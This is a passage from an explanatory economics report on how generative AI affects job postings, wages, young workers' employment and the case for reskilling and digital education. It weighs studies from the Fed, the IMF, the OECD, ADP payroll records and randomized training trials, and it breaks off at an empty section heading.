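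In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, the Dallas Fed economists Dodini and Smith also found a relative decline. They studied Texan postings using a measure of exposure from the AI company Anthropic, based on the tasks people use its Claude models for. For each additional 10 percentage points in the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, postings were 5 percent lower by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent lower by early 2025. Results were similar for postings nationwide.

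European evidence is especially useful because some of it doesn't depend on scraped websites. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) reports on an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. The indicator uses vacancies that employers register with France Travail, the French public employment service. In the third quarter of 2026, French occupations with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI had 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release than less exposed occupations in the same sector. The figures were 10.8 percent for Germany and 10.2 percent for Sweden.

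These percentages can't be ranked. The World Bank compares two halves of the labor market, while the Dallas and French figures are for a 10-point difference in exposure, measured on different scales. The IMF's figure of nearly 10 percent for Asia uses yet another index. All of these figures show a decline, and the French result makes it unlikely that the decline results only from how Lightcast collects advertisements.

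### Where it does not

Audoly and colleagues at the New York Fed used the same data supplier and the same Anthropic exposure measure as the Dallas Fed's economists but reached a more skeptical conclusion. They found a relative decline in postings for exposed occupations, but it began before 2022, showed no clear further break after ChatGPT's release and stabilized after 2023.

One possible reason for the difference is that the Dallas economists compared occupations within industries. The New York team allowed for permanent differences between occupations and for changes in hiring across the economy, but apparently not for changes within particular industries. If software companies started cutting back before ChatGPT, programmers would fall behind earlier in the New York comparison than in the Dallas one. Another difference in method is that the New York team counted an occupation as highly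 exposed if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Dallas estimate uses the whole range of scores.

The British result looks more like the New York one. Kelly Services, a staffing firm, summarizes a Bloomberg Economics analysis that found British vacancies in the most exposed roles were already declining before ChatGPT. In France, however, Coface found no significant link between exposure and vacancies before ChatGPT, and the decline began to show in the third quarter of 2023. In Asia, too, the two groups had moved almost in parallel until then.

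The studies' results also differ on whether the gap is still growing. It leveled off in the IMF's Asian data and in New York's American data. It tripled between the first and third years in the World Bank's American study, and it was still widening in France in 2026. The leveling off in Asia therefore doesn't establish a general rule about how AI affects hiring.

Two other results seem to contradict the decline. *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), by the Luxembourg research institute LISER, covers more than 75 million postings in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Vacancies requiring AI skills rose by 29 percent between 2018 and 2023, and advertisements in exposed occupations also increased. But the data end in 2023, just as the French decline was becoming visible, and an absolute increase doesn't rule out a relative decline.

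The OECD's latest *Economic Outlook* found no sign of widespread industry-level job displacement, Fortune (2026) reports. In most economies, vacancies rose more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others over the year to April 2026. Exposed occupations can still decline when this happens, because every industry employs people in many occupations. The OECD's comparison also starts in 2025, after most of the decline in Asia. A recovery from that lower level would be compatible with the IMF's findings, but it is hard to reconcile with the still-growing gap in France.

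Results for entry-level jobs conflict too. Liu and colleagues found larger losses where employers ask for little experience (20 percent) or no advanced degree (18 percent). Audoly and colleagues found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel, and Coface found similar declines at every level of experience. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior postings fell more than senior ones, but the gap opened in 2021 and 2022, during the recovery from the pandemic. The difference that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT disappeared when they accounted for how easily people could do each job remotely.

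### Work that never appears online

All these counts miss jobs that employers fill without a public advertisement. Dodini and Smith note that Lightcast has too few openings in farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. The gap is larger in poorer countries because many people there work informally (without a contract) or in villages where employers hire people they know.

Few jobs that aren't advertised online require AI skills, so leaving them out makes AI skills look more common than they are. If 7 percent of online advertisements list AI skills, but only a third of hiring happens online and none of the other jobs require them, the share across all hiring is a little over 2 percent. A decline in online postings for office jobs also affects a smaller part of the labor market than it appears to in the data.

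The comparison between exposed and less exposed occupations can also be misleading if more employers start advertising online. Suppose there are 1,000 online advertisements for programmers and 1,000 for cleaners, and cleaning companies then advertise another 110 openings online that they used to fill by word of mouth. Programmer postings would fall by about 10 percent relative to cleaner postings, even though hiring had not changed.

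Researchers can correct part of this by weighting. The OECD paper on the AI workforce takes the share of AI skills within each occupation from advertisements and the size of each occupation from household surveys. Adrjan and colleagues weight job titles by employment and keep the weights fixed, so a boom in advertisements for programmers does not raise programmers' share of the total. Weighting doesn't help if the advertised jobs in an occupation differ from the unadvertised ones. For example, a bank may advertise for an accountant who can use AI, while a family shop may have a relative do its accounts without advertising the job.

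### Duplicates and advertisements nobody answers for

Duplicates inflate the share of postings that ask for AI skills if employers advertise for AI engineers on more job boards than they do for waiters. They distort the trend in hiring only if duplication changes more in exposed occupations than in others. Azuara and Jaramillo filter out duplicates and reposts, as Lightcast does with its 60-day check. They point out that recruitment agencies often leave out the employer's name. This makes filtering harder, because two agencies' advertisements for the same accounting job can look like two openings.

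Some advertisements never lead to a hire, perhaps because the employer is collecting résumés or can't find anyone suitable. The OECD reports that businesses are struggling to find workers who can use AI, so openings that require AI skills may stay unfilled longer than others. An employer that reposts one after three months could add a second posting to Lightcast's count. That would overstate the demand for AI skills, and it would understate the fall in actual hiring if the unfilled openings are mostly in exposed occupations. Postings alone can't show how large these errors are. Dodini and Smith recommend checking postings against employment and wage records, and have used administrative data from Texas to follow recent graduates.

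### Changing websites

The fall of more than 60 percent in Latin American advertisements is probably too large to reflect hiring alone. Azuara and Jaramillo suggest a slowing economy or weaker demand for workers, but Google Jobs may also have stopped including some sites. Losing a site can change the mix of jobs counted, because Computrabajo, for example, carries many jobs that need little training, while LinkedIn has more professional ones. If 30 of 1,000 advertisements mention AI, the share is 3 percent. It rises to 5 percent if Google Jobs drops a site that carried 400 of the 1,000, all for shop and warehouse jobs and none mentioning AI. Losing a site for professionals would lower the share and would also look like a fall in hiring for exposed occupations.

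Comparing occupations corrects for changes in coverage that affect all of them equally, but not for the loss of a specialized job site. Another solution is to follow the same employers, as Dodini and Smith did with Texan firms that appeared in the data for the whole period. The more exposed firms cut their postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026, close to the result for occupations. Firms entering or leaving the data are therefore unlikely to have caused the decline, although a firm can still move its advertisements to a site that Lightcast doesn't cover.

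### AI as a fashionable word

When employers add AI terms to postings for show, counts of those terms overstate the demand for AI skills, but the hiring result isn't affected. Counts understate demand when employers take a skill for granted and stop listing it, as they now do with search engines and may eventually do with prompts. Stanford HAI found that the share of American AI postings mentioning ChatGPT, chatbots or conversational AI fell in 2025, while terms for agents became more common. Some of that shift is a real change in the work, but some may only be a change in what employers call it.

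Classifying what the job requires, as Adrjan and colleagues do, should filter out boasts about the company, but it can't filter out requirements that the employer doesn't mean. To detect those, researchers would need to ask the people hired whether they use AI, or check whether employers reject applicants who can't.

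## Whether AI skills bring better pay and access to jobs

The IMF's claim that AI opens new career pathways depends on whether people who learn AI skills earn more or find work more easily. The evidence comes from advertised wages, payroll records and experiments with made-up job applicants. Advertisements that list AI skills offer higher pay. But there is little sign that these skills help people enter an occupation they don't already work in, and young people are finding fewer openings in the occupations where AI is most useful.

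### What counts as a new skill

In the IMF's January 2026 study, Jaumotte and colleagues looked at new skills of every kind before turning to AI. They used Lightcast job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Denmark, Brazil and South Africa. Lightcast's catalog has more than 30,000 skills. They called a skill new if 2010 and 2011 accounted for less than 1 percent of the American postings that listed it from 2010 to 2024. A skill listed equally often in all 15 years would have about 13 percent of its postings in the first two.

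By this definition, Amazon's cloud computing platform counts as a new skill for software developers, and Tableau, a program for exploring data, counts as one for data analysts. Because the definition is based on the names of skills, a skill can count as new even when the work is much the same, as when an analyst switches from making charts in Excel to making them in Tableau.

About 1 in 10 postings in the advanced economies listed at least one new skill, compared with about 1 in 20 in Brazil and South Africa. Jaumotte and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the kinds of jobs in each country, because employers ask for new skills mostly in professional, technical and managerial work. The share of postings listing AI skills in 2024 was highest in Denmark and the United States and below 2 percent in Brazil and South Africa.

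New skills spread quickly between countries. They typically appeared in Danish and British postings two to four months after American ones, and in Brazilian and South African postings after eight or nine months. But these lags measure the time to the first posting in each country, so a single advertisement counts as the skill's arrival.

Occupations whose postings list more new skills tend to be growing. Software development is an exception. Its share of American postings fell between 2021 and 2024, even though its postings list many new skills.

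### What advertisements offer to pay

To estimate the wage premium, Jaumotte and colleagues compared wages in American and British postings from the same year, county, industry and occupation between 2020 and 2024, adjusting for the number of skills each posting listed. For example, they might compare two 2023 advertisements for accountants at insurance companies in the same county, where both list ten skills but only one advertisement includes a new skill.

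| What the posting lists | Premium in the United States | Premium in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Any new skill | About 3% | About 3% |
| Four or more new skills | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| An AI-building skill | Above 8% | About 7.5–8% |
| An AI-using skill | Close to 2% | About 7.5–8% |

In the United States, new skills unrelated to AI had a premium of about 2.5 percent, so learning to use AI was worth no more than learning another new skill. On a salary of $60,000, the premium would be about $1,200 a year for a skill in using AI, which employers asked for more often, and at least $4,800 for a skill in building it.

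One possible reason is that using a chatbot is easy to learn, so employers don't have to pay much for that skill. That doesn't explain why British employers offered as much pay for using AI as for building it. British advertisements may mention AI tools mainly for more demanding jobs.

These premiums don't show how much a given worker would gain by learning AI skills. The comparison doesn't account for the employer, and a large bank may pay more than a small one whether or not it asks for AI skills. It also doesn't account for experience, so a trainee accountant and an accountant with ten years of experience count as the same occupation. If employers list AI skills more often for senior positions, part of the premium is pay for experience. Advertised wages may also differ from what the person hired earns.

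American postings with recently invented job titles were about twice as likely to list a new skill as postings with older titles (16.8 percent compared with 8.8 percent), but they didn't offer higher wages. The wage premium is associated with the skills themselves rather than with new titles.

### Employment where demand for AI skills grew

Higher pay for some workers could come with fewer jobs for others. Jaumotte and colleagues therefore compared American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 2013 and 2023. Employers in a booming area might ask for new skills because of the boom, so the researchers needed a measure of demand that local booms couldn't affect. They predicted each area's demand from the occupations its residents had in 2000 and from how often employers in California and the United Kingdom listed new skills in 2013.

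For each additional percentage point in the share of postings with new skills, wages rose by 2.3 percent and employment by 1.3 percent. The average increase in new skills over the whole period would predict 4.3 percent more employment and 5.3 percent more people. Many of the extra jobs may therefore have gone to newcomers rather than to residents who had been out of work.

Managers, engineers and other highly skilled workers gained the most. Low-skilled workers also gained, probably because better-paid neighbors spent more on services such as restaurants. Middle-skilled office and factory workers saw no clear benefit. In Germany, each percentage-point increase in new skills raised local wages by 0.9 percent between 2019 and 2023 but had no significant effect on employment.

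AI skills did not bring even this overall growth in American employment. In occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it, such as clerical work, employment was 6.3 percent lower for each additional percentage point of demand for AI skills, five years after those skills first appeared in an area's postings. Demand rose by 0.57 percentage points, and multiplying the two gives the study's headline figure of 3.6 percent lower employment.

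If two areas would otherwise each have had 100,000 such workers, the one with the average rise in demand for AI skills would have about 96,400. This decline is relative and doesn't mean that 3,600 people were unemployed, since some clerks may have moved to another area or taken a different job at the same company.

The comparison is more convincing than a simple ranking of areas because it follows changes over time, which accounts for permanent differences between places such as San Francisco and Cleveland. But it can't rule out a common cause. For example, a bank might hire machine-learning engineers in the same years as it moves its clerical work abroad, and the clerks would have lost their jobs even if the bank hadn't hired the engineers.

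It is also weak evidence about the effects of chatbots. The study came out in January 2026, so employers in any area with five years of results must have started asking for AI skills by about 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They mostly wanted people who could build prediction software. Chatbots can write letters and answer customers, so they could affect clerical work more, or differently.

Employment did not change significantly in occupations with high exposure to AI and high complementarity with it. That is better than a decline, but the argument that AI creates new opportunities should be strongest in these occupations.

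### Young workers on American payrolls

Payroll records, unlike job postings, can be used to count employed people by age. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. The latest version, from August 2026, covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They included only firms that were in the data for the whole period, so that a new ADP client wouldn't look like job growth. They then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

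Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

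The November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), gave a relative decline of 16 percent. That figure came from a statistical model that allowed for changes at each firm, so the difference between 16 and 19 percent doesn't measure how much the gap grew. The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026 when measured by the newer, simpler method.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer newcomers, which fits the decline in postings better than a wave of layoffs would. Young workers in exposed occupations left their jobs less often than before, and their departures fell at least as much as those of young workers in the least exposed occupations.

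The growing gap is consistent with the IMF's Asian data, in which the decline in postings leveled off, because a lasting drop in hiring takes years to fully affect employment. For workers aged 22 to 25, it could take about four years, since everyone now in that group will have aged out by then.

Changes in employment also varied with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that separates requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Where this kind of use was higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percent lower. In occupations where people mostly use AI for help, employment of young workers did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew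 somewhat faster.

A possible explanation is that AI can substitute for textbook knowledge but helps people who have learned from practice. A new accounting graduate knows the rules, which a language model can also supply. An accountant with 15 years of experience may know which client is likely to have hidden something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found patterns consistent with this explanation, but the link between textbook knowledge and slower growth was no longer significant once they controlled for education.

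None of this evidence shows whether AI skills protect young workers. The exposure scores describe occupations, and payroll records don't measure workers' AI skills, so a 23-year-old programmer who is excellent with AI counts the same as one who avoids it.

### Objections to the payroll study

Critics have pointed out that employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree, but say this was a return to normal after a boom. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points from its pre-pandemic level, relative to the least exposed occupations. It had returned to roughly that level by November 2022, but then fell about 17 points further, which a return to normal would not explain.

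High interest rates might also explain the gap, though it hardly changed when the study allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to them. That result is weak evidence because the measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and started to fall. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June that the pattern was not going away, whatever it was.

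Education is harder to separate from AI as a cause, because exposed occupations employ many graduates and a weak graduate labor market could look like an effect of AI. In the study's main comparison, the most exposed occupations lost 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts that gap to 9 points, and to 6 in a second sample, where the result is no longer statistically significant.

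Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. They also found a gap in occupations with few graduates, where problems specific to graduates are less likely to be the cause. Both replies are reasonable, but in occupations where most workers have degrees, employment fell by similar amounts at different levels of AI exposure. AI may explain about half of the original gap, though the share could be higher or lower.

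Findings also conflict on how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the economists Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings and found that the link weakened greatly after adjusting for remote work. In the payroll data, the link remained after a similar adjustment. The studies define junior workers differently, which may account for some of the conflict.

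The most serious doubt is how far the numbers apply outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. A census survey of American households shows a gap of only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey result could easily be due to chance. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, but disagree in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations.

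Part of the difference may come from the survey, because a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration affected the 2024 totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still advise against applying the size of their result to the whole economy. Some young people missing from large firms may have found work at small ones. The version of the estimate that allows for changes at each firm has also become less stable since the researchers improved their handling of the data.

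Government employment records offer some support. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes monthly updates of the payroll results, reports that a Census Bureau study by Tucker found a fall in early-career hiring in AI-exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of that decline may have started before the release.

### What happens to new graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

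The payroll study found that base pay changed little and that starting pay for young workers had no clear relation to exposure. This and the fall in earnings can both be true because the two studies cover different people. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the payroll figures for programmers, but still lowers the average earnings of computer science majors. Pay can therefore hold steady for those who get into an occupation while it falls for those who trained for it. The payroll figures also exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter more in well-paid jobs.

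Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment. This is reassuring about mass unemployment but less so about careers, because a graduate working in a shop counts as employed. The sample also includes nurses and teachers, whose results could hide a problem among programmers. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was related to whether people can do an occupation's work remotely, which supports the critics who blame remote work.

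### Applications with and without AI skills

Researchers can test whether AI skills help applicants by sending employers made-up applications that differ only in those skills. For *Do AI skills improve employment chances?*, Danilov, Firpo and Niemann (2024) sent 1,185 such applications for entry-level jobs in the United Kingdom between March and November 2021, one to each company. The jobs were in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. Every applicant had a master's degree and a year of experience. Half the applications, chosen at random, also listed AI skills, such as machine learning, and an online course in AI.

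Applicants with AI skills received an interview invitation 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent for applicants without them. The rates for all positive replies, including requests to call back, were 16.2 and 13.4 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of less than about 4 percentage points in invitations, so it rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one.

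Results varied by type of job. In marketing, 24 percent of applicants with AI skills got a positive reply, twice the rate for those without. In engineering, the rates were 20 percent with AI skills and 8 percent without. In IT, applicants with AI skills did worse, at 13 percent compared with 20, though this difference could be due to chance. Danilov and colleagues made a dozen such comparisons, so one or two could show a large difference by chance. The gains in marketing and engineering need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

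The researchers also showed the résumés to 771 people with hiring experience, to check whether employers might have overlooked the AI skills. About 95 percent remembered which résumé listed them. They expected that applicant to get more interviews, and thought the applicant had better digital skills but weaker social skills and was slightly more likely to be overqualified.

Recruiters' expectations in a survey may therefore differ from what employers do. The same caution applies to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Hire AI*, in which 1,800 recruiters and personnel specialists in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany judged invented CVs with different AI certificates. Such an experiment can isolate the effect of a certificate, but the participants are not making real hiring decisions.

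A second British experiment with fake applications, by the economist Nick Drydakis, had a much more positive result. Higher Ed Dive reports that he sent each of 680 companies applications from two 21-year-old male graduates, only one of whom had studied a module called "AI in business". Applicants with the module got an interview 54 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those without it. Drydakis also sent similar pairs from women to 658 other companies.

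Even without the module, Drydakis's male applicants were almost four times as likely to get an interview as those in the other experiment, so the vacancies or the applications must have been very different. Sending each company two nearly identical applications may also have widened the gap between applicants with and without the module, because a small advantage can decide the outcome when a company wants to meet only one candidate. Real shortlists work this way too, but one applicant's gain may then be another's loss. If every graduate took the module, it would no longer help any of them stand out.

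Danilov and colleagues ran their experiment before ChatGPT was released, when listing AI skills suggested some technical training. Employers in 2026 may be more interested in AI skills, or may assume that every young applicant can use a chatbot.

Fake applications can only measure employers' first reactions. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali et al., 2026) describes a trial that gives some real applicants AI training before recruitment. It is designed to measure both whether they get hired and how well they then perform at work, which would show whether the training improves their work or only their CVs.

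### Who can enter the new roles

People already working in an occupation are in the best position to benefit from AI skills. The wage premiums come from comparisons within occupations, so they apply more to an accountant who learns to use AI than to a waiter who hopes to become an accountant. Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have also kept their jobs so far. Much of what employers want, such as connecting AI to a company's own knowledge, is easier for someone who knows the company.

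Many of the new roles also favor people with degrees. Jaumotte and colleagues found that, in nearly 18 million profiles of American workers, 85 percent of people who listed new skills had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't. Graduates in computing, science, engineering and mathematics accounted for nearly 60 percent of skills for building AI, while skills for using it were spread much more widely across subjects. The profiles don't show what employers require, and people without degrees may be less likely to list their skills.

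Some AI-building jobs are never opened to outside applicants. Jaumotte and colleagues describe companies that buy a smaller firm to get its staff, which was reportedly part of Google's reason for buying the AI company DeepMind in 2014. After such purchases, the buyers slowed their outside hiring for new skills.

Beginners have a harder time because employers are hiring fewer of them in occupations where AI could do much of the work, even though they may be as good with AI as anyone. The experiments suggest that AI skills may help some beginners compete for the remaining openings, perhaps in marketing or engineering. In the Indeed postings, however, AI use was far more common in jobs that already required advanced digital skills, so a beginner would usually need those skills too.

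The case that AI skills help people change careers is the weakest. About 5 percent of workers in the IMF's Asian data change occupation in a year, and there is no visible movement toward work less exposed to AI. None of the wage, payroll or hiring studies follow people who switch occupations after learning AI skills. A call center worker can learn to write prompts in a few weeks, but an employer looking for a marketing assistant who uses AI will still want someone who knows marketing. Training for a job building AI would usually take much longer, and the worker would have to pay for it and live on less while studying, with no guarantee of a job.

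## What the findings imply for reskilling and digital education

The IMF's 110-economy study recommends digital education and reskilling for workers. Digital education follows most directly from the rise in demand for AI skills. Reskilling responds to the fall in hiring in exposed occupations, because people who would have found work there may need to learn different tasks or a different occupation. The study's outline doesn't specify how long the training should last, who should pay for it or which workers should get it first.

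Others gave similar advice that October. China Daily reports that the IMF's Asian outlook recommended that governments promote good jobs, help workers learn skills and make it easier for them to move. Srinivasan advised members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to train their workforces and support lifelong learning. The journalist 林 suggests that Taiwanese job seekers practice using AI tools, organizing data and checking the results. This advice appears beside Kirti's remarks but is 林's own.

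### From an advertisement to a job

The case for training depends on four claims: employers want AI skills, workers lack them, training can teach them, and employers then hire people who complete the training. Job postings are good evidence only for the first claim.

An advertisement for an accountant who can use AI doesn't show whether accountants already have that skill. To find out, a researcher would need to test workers or check whether such vacancies stay open longer than others. Higher advertised pay is some evidence of a shortage, but employers may also be paying for experience.

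The last two steps need evaluations of training. People who sign up for a course are often more ambitious than those who don't, and might have done better without it. The best evaluations therefore admit applicants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. Even a lottery can't show whether the winners filled new jobs or jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

### The Skill Imbalance Index

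In their January study, Jaumotte and colleagues argue that training should come first in some countries but not in others. They built a Skill Imbalance Index to distinguish the two groups. It compares demand for new skills of every kind with the supply of graduates likely to have them.

For demand, they took the share of American postings in each occupation that list a new skill and applied it to the mix of occupations in each country. For supply, they took the share of American graduates in each field who list new skills and applied it to each country's graduates from 2013 to 2021. They divided both results by the American figure, subtracted supply from demand and scaled the answer to lie between –1 and 1:

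Index = (relative demand – relative supply) ÷ the largest gap in any country

A country with 1.2 times the American demand and 0.7 times the American supply has a gap of 0.5. If the largest gap anywhere is 1.25, the country's index is 0.4. A positive index means demand is high relative to supply, and a negative one means the reverse.

| Countries | Position | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, Sweden, Netherlands, Brazil | Demand is high relative to supply | Train more workers, teach IT in every field of study and strengthen science and engineering education |
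| Ireland, Poland, Australia | Supply is high relative to demand | Encourage innovation, make it easier to start a business and improve access to finance |
| Chile, Estonia | The imbalance is smaller | Less urgent, but both kinds of policy may be needed later |

Training alone would do little for the second group, which needs more employers who can use existing skills. If a city has 100 graduates who can analyze data and employers have work for 60 of them, training another 20 raises the number without such work from 40 to 60. Some would emigrate or take jobs that don't use the skill.

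The advice on credit and innovation rests on a comparison of large American companies. Those that asked for new skills tended to be younger and more innovative, and had less trouble raising money. A manufacturer that can't borrow to replace its software has little use for someone trained on the replacement. But easier credit won't necessarily make a cautious company adopt AI, since the comparison doesn't show that a lack of money held the others back.

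The index also hides differences in the level of demand. Brazil is in the same group as Sweden, but its predicted demand is among the lowest of the 36 countries. Its index is high because its supply is lower still, at about a third of the Irish or Polish level. A Swede who retrains would have far more openings to apply for than a Brazilian. Ireland is the opposite case, with more predicted demand than the United States and an even larger lead in graduates.

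The method sets the United States' score at zero, so a zero for another country means only that its balance between workers and jobs is the same as the American one. If American employers are short of people with new skills, employers in those countries may be too. The method also assumes that a Polish engineering graduate has the same skills as an American one, and it leaves out skills that people bring from abroad, which Luxembourg already relies on.

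Jaumotte and colleagues' second index measures countries' readiness to supply skills in future. It adds adult training and adults' test scores in literacy and numeracy to the supply of graduates. Ireland, Finland and Denmark score highest, and Chile, Italy and Hungary are near the bottom. Supply is already strong relative to demand in the three leading countries, so the advice for them is still to help firms use the skills.

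Neither index is specific to AI, and the graduates they count finished before ChatGPT existed. For AI, Jaumotte and colleagues make a more general recommendation, which is to teach IT skills to students in all subjects, not only future specialists, because many firms will buy ready-made AI tools or hire outside help instead of building their own technical teams.

### Training for a particular industry

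The most encouraging trial results come from American programs that train people with low incomes for jobs in one industry, such as health care or IT. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomized evaluations and found that earnings rose 12 to 34 percent after training. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. The programs selected applicants carefully, taught skills that local employers wanted and helped with problems such as childcare.

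One of the four, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people with four training providers and cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per person. In the second year, people offered a place earned 14 percent more on average than those who lost the lottery. At Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for IT support, the gain was about 25 percent. Results at the other three were weaker, so the same model can work better with one provider than with another.

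Year Up, another of the four, is longer and more expensive. It gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often in IT or financial services. In the trial of 2,544 participants, those offered a place earned about $1,900 more per quarter soon after the program, and the gain was similar five years later. The program cost about $28,000 per person, but employers covered more than half by paying for their interns.

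These results apply to people the programs accepted. Providers turned away many applicants they thought unlikely to finish, and nobody knows how much those people would have gained. The trials also took place before ChatGPT. IT support and back-office finance were good fields to train for in 2013, but both are now exposed to AI. The method of finding out what employers need before designing the course seems likely to carry over.

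A broader trial had worse results. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) evaluated the main American public workforce program in a trial of more than 34,000 people. Help from career advisers raised earnings, but also offering money for training had no measurable added effect within 30 months. Many people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, which weakens the comparison. Still, the program's training vouchers, which can be used for any course on a list, are closer to what most governments offer than a bank internship is.

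### Retraining after losing a job

Workers who lose a job in mid-career are harder to help than young people starting out, since their experience often loses value when they change occupation. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied Americans who lost their jobs to foreign competition and applied for a federal program of retraining and extended unemployment benefits. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so whether similar workers got help depended partly on who handled their case.

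Workers who got help with retraining gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't get help. Their yearly earnings advantage shrank throughout the decade and had disappeared by the end.

The study closest to the IMF's recommendation is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues. They used records of more than 1.6 million training periods in American public programs between 2012 and 2023, and compared the earnings of people who trained with those of similar people who only got help looking for work.

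Training raised pay for workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by about 25 percent less than for workers from less exposed occupations. Among the highly exposed workers, those who trained for occupations where AI matters more gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. For example, if general training raised a worker's pay by $1,000 a quarter, training for an AI-intensive occupation would have raised it by about $710.

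This suggests that AI training may not be the best choice for a displaced clerk. But the workers weren't randomly assigned, and those who aimed for AI-intensive work may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. Nearly all of them trained before employers had much experience with chatbots. The gains also came mainly from the most recent years, when American employers were struggling to find staff. They could be smaller when hiring is weak, which is when more people need to retrain.

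German evidence from the January study points in the same direction but is less certain. In regions where few workers had taken part in retraining or apprenticeships, employment fell as demand for new skills grew. The effect was less negative in regions with more retraining, though that difference could be due to chance. Union membership made a clearer difference. Employment held up better where more workers were members, perhaps because unions accepted smaller pay rises in return for keeping jobs.

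### Digital education in schools and universities

"Digital education" can mean teaching people to use technology or using technology to teach them something else. A school can use technology to teach other subjects without teaching students how to use it, and buying computers doesn't guarantee that the school will do either.

Peru gave laptops to children in poor rural areas under the One Laptop per Child program. Cristia and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared schools chosen by lottery and found no improvement in mathematics or language after about 15 months, even though pupils had roughly one computer each. Teachers had received little help using the laptops for lessons.

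Software that adapts to each pupil has done better. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) studied 619 pupils in Delhi who had applied to after-school centers that combined such software with help from an assistant. After four and a half months, pupils who had won a place by lottery scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi than those who had not. The mathematics gain is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. Many of the pupils were several years behind, and the software started from what they knew instead of from the textbook for their grade.

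A Nigerian trial came closer to teaching AI skills. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week after-school program in which secondary pupils practiced English with a chatbot, with teachers' guidance. Their scores on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI rose by 0.31 standard deviations. The trial doesn't show whether the pupils kept what they learned or used it at work.

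Practice with AI can also hinder learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave almost 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without one, but did 17 percent worse on an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A graduate who can't solve a problem unaided is a poor choice for employers who want people to check AI's work.

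Universities can reach more adults by teaching online, but quality may suffer. Bettinger, Fox and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Classrooms*, studied a large for-profit American university that offered the same courses online and in person. Taking a course online lowered students' grades by 0.44 points on a four-point scale. That comparison is less relevant to working parents who cannot attend in person, because their alternative is taking no course.

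Evidence on whether employers value online courses is modestly positive. In *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, Athey and Palikot (2024) ran an experiment with more than 800,000 people, mostly in developing countries, who had finished technology or business courses on Coursera. They encouraged half of them to display their certificates on LinkedIn. That half was 6 percent more likely to report a new job within a year, an increase that would raise a 17 percent chance to 18 percent. The experiment measured the benefit of displaying a certificate, so the value of the course itself could be larger or smaller.

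### Connections, languages and simpler tools

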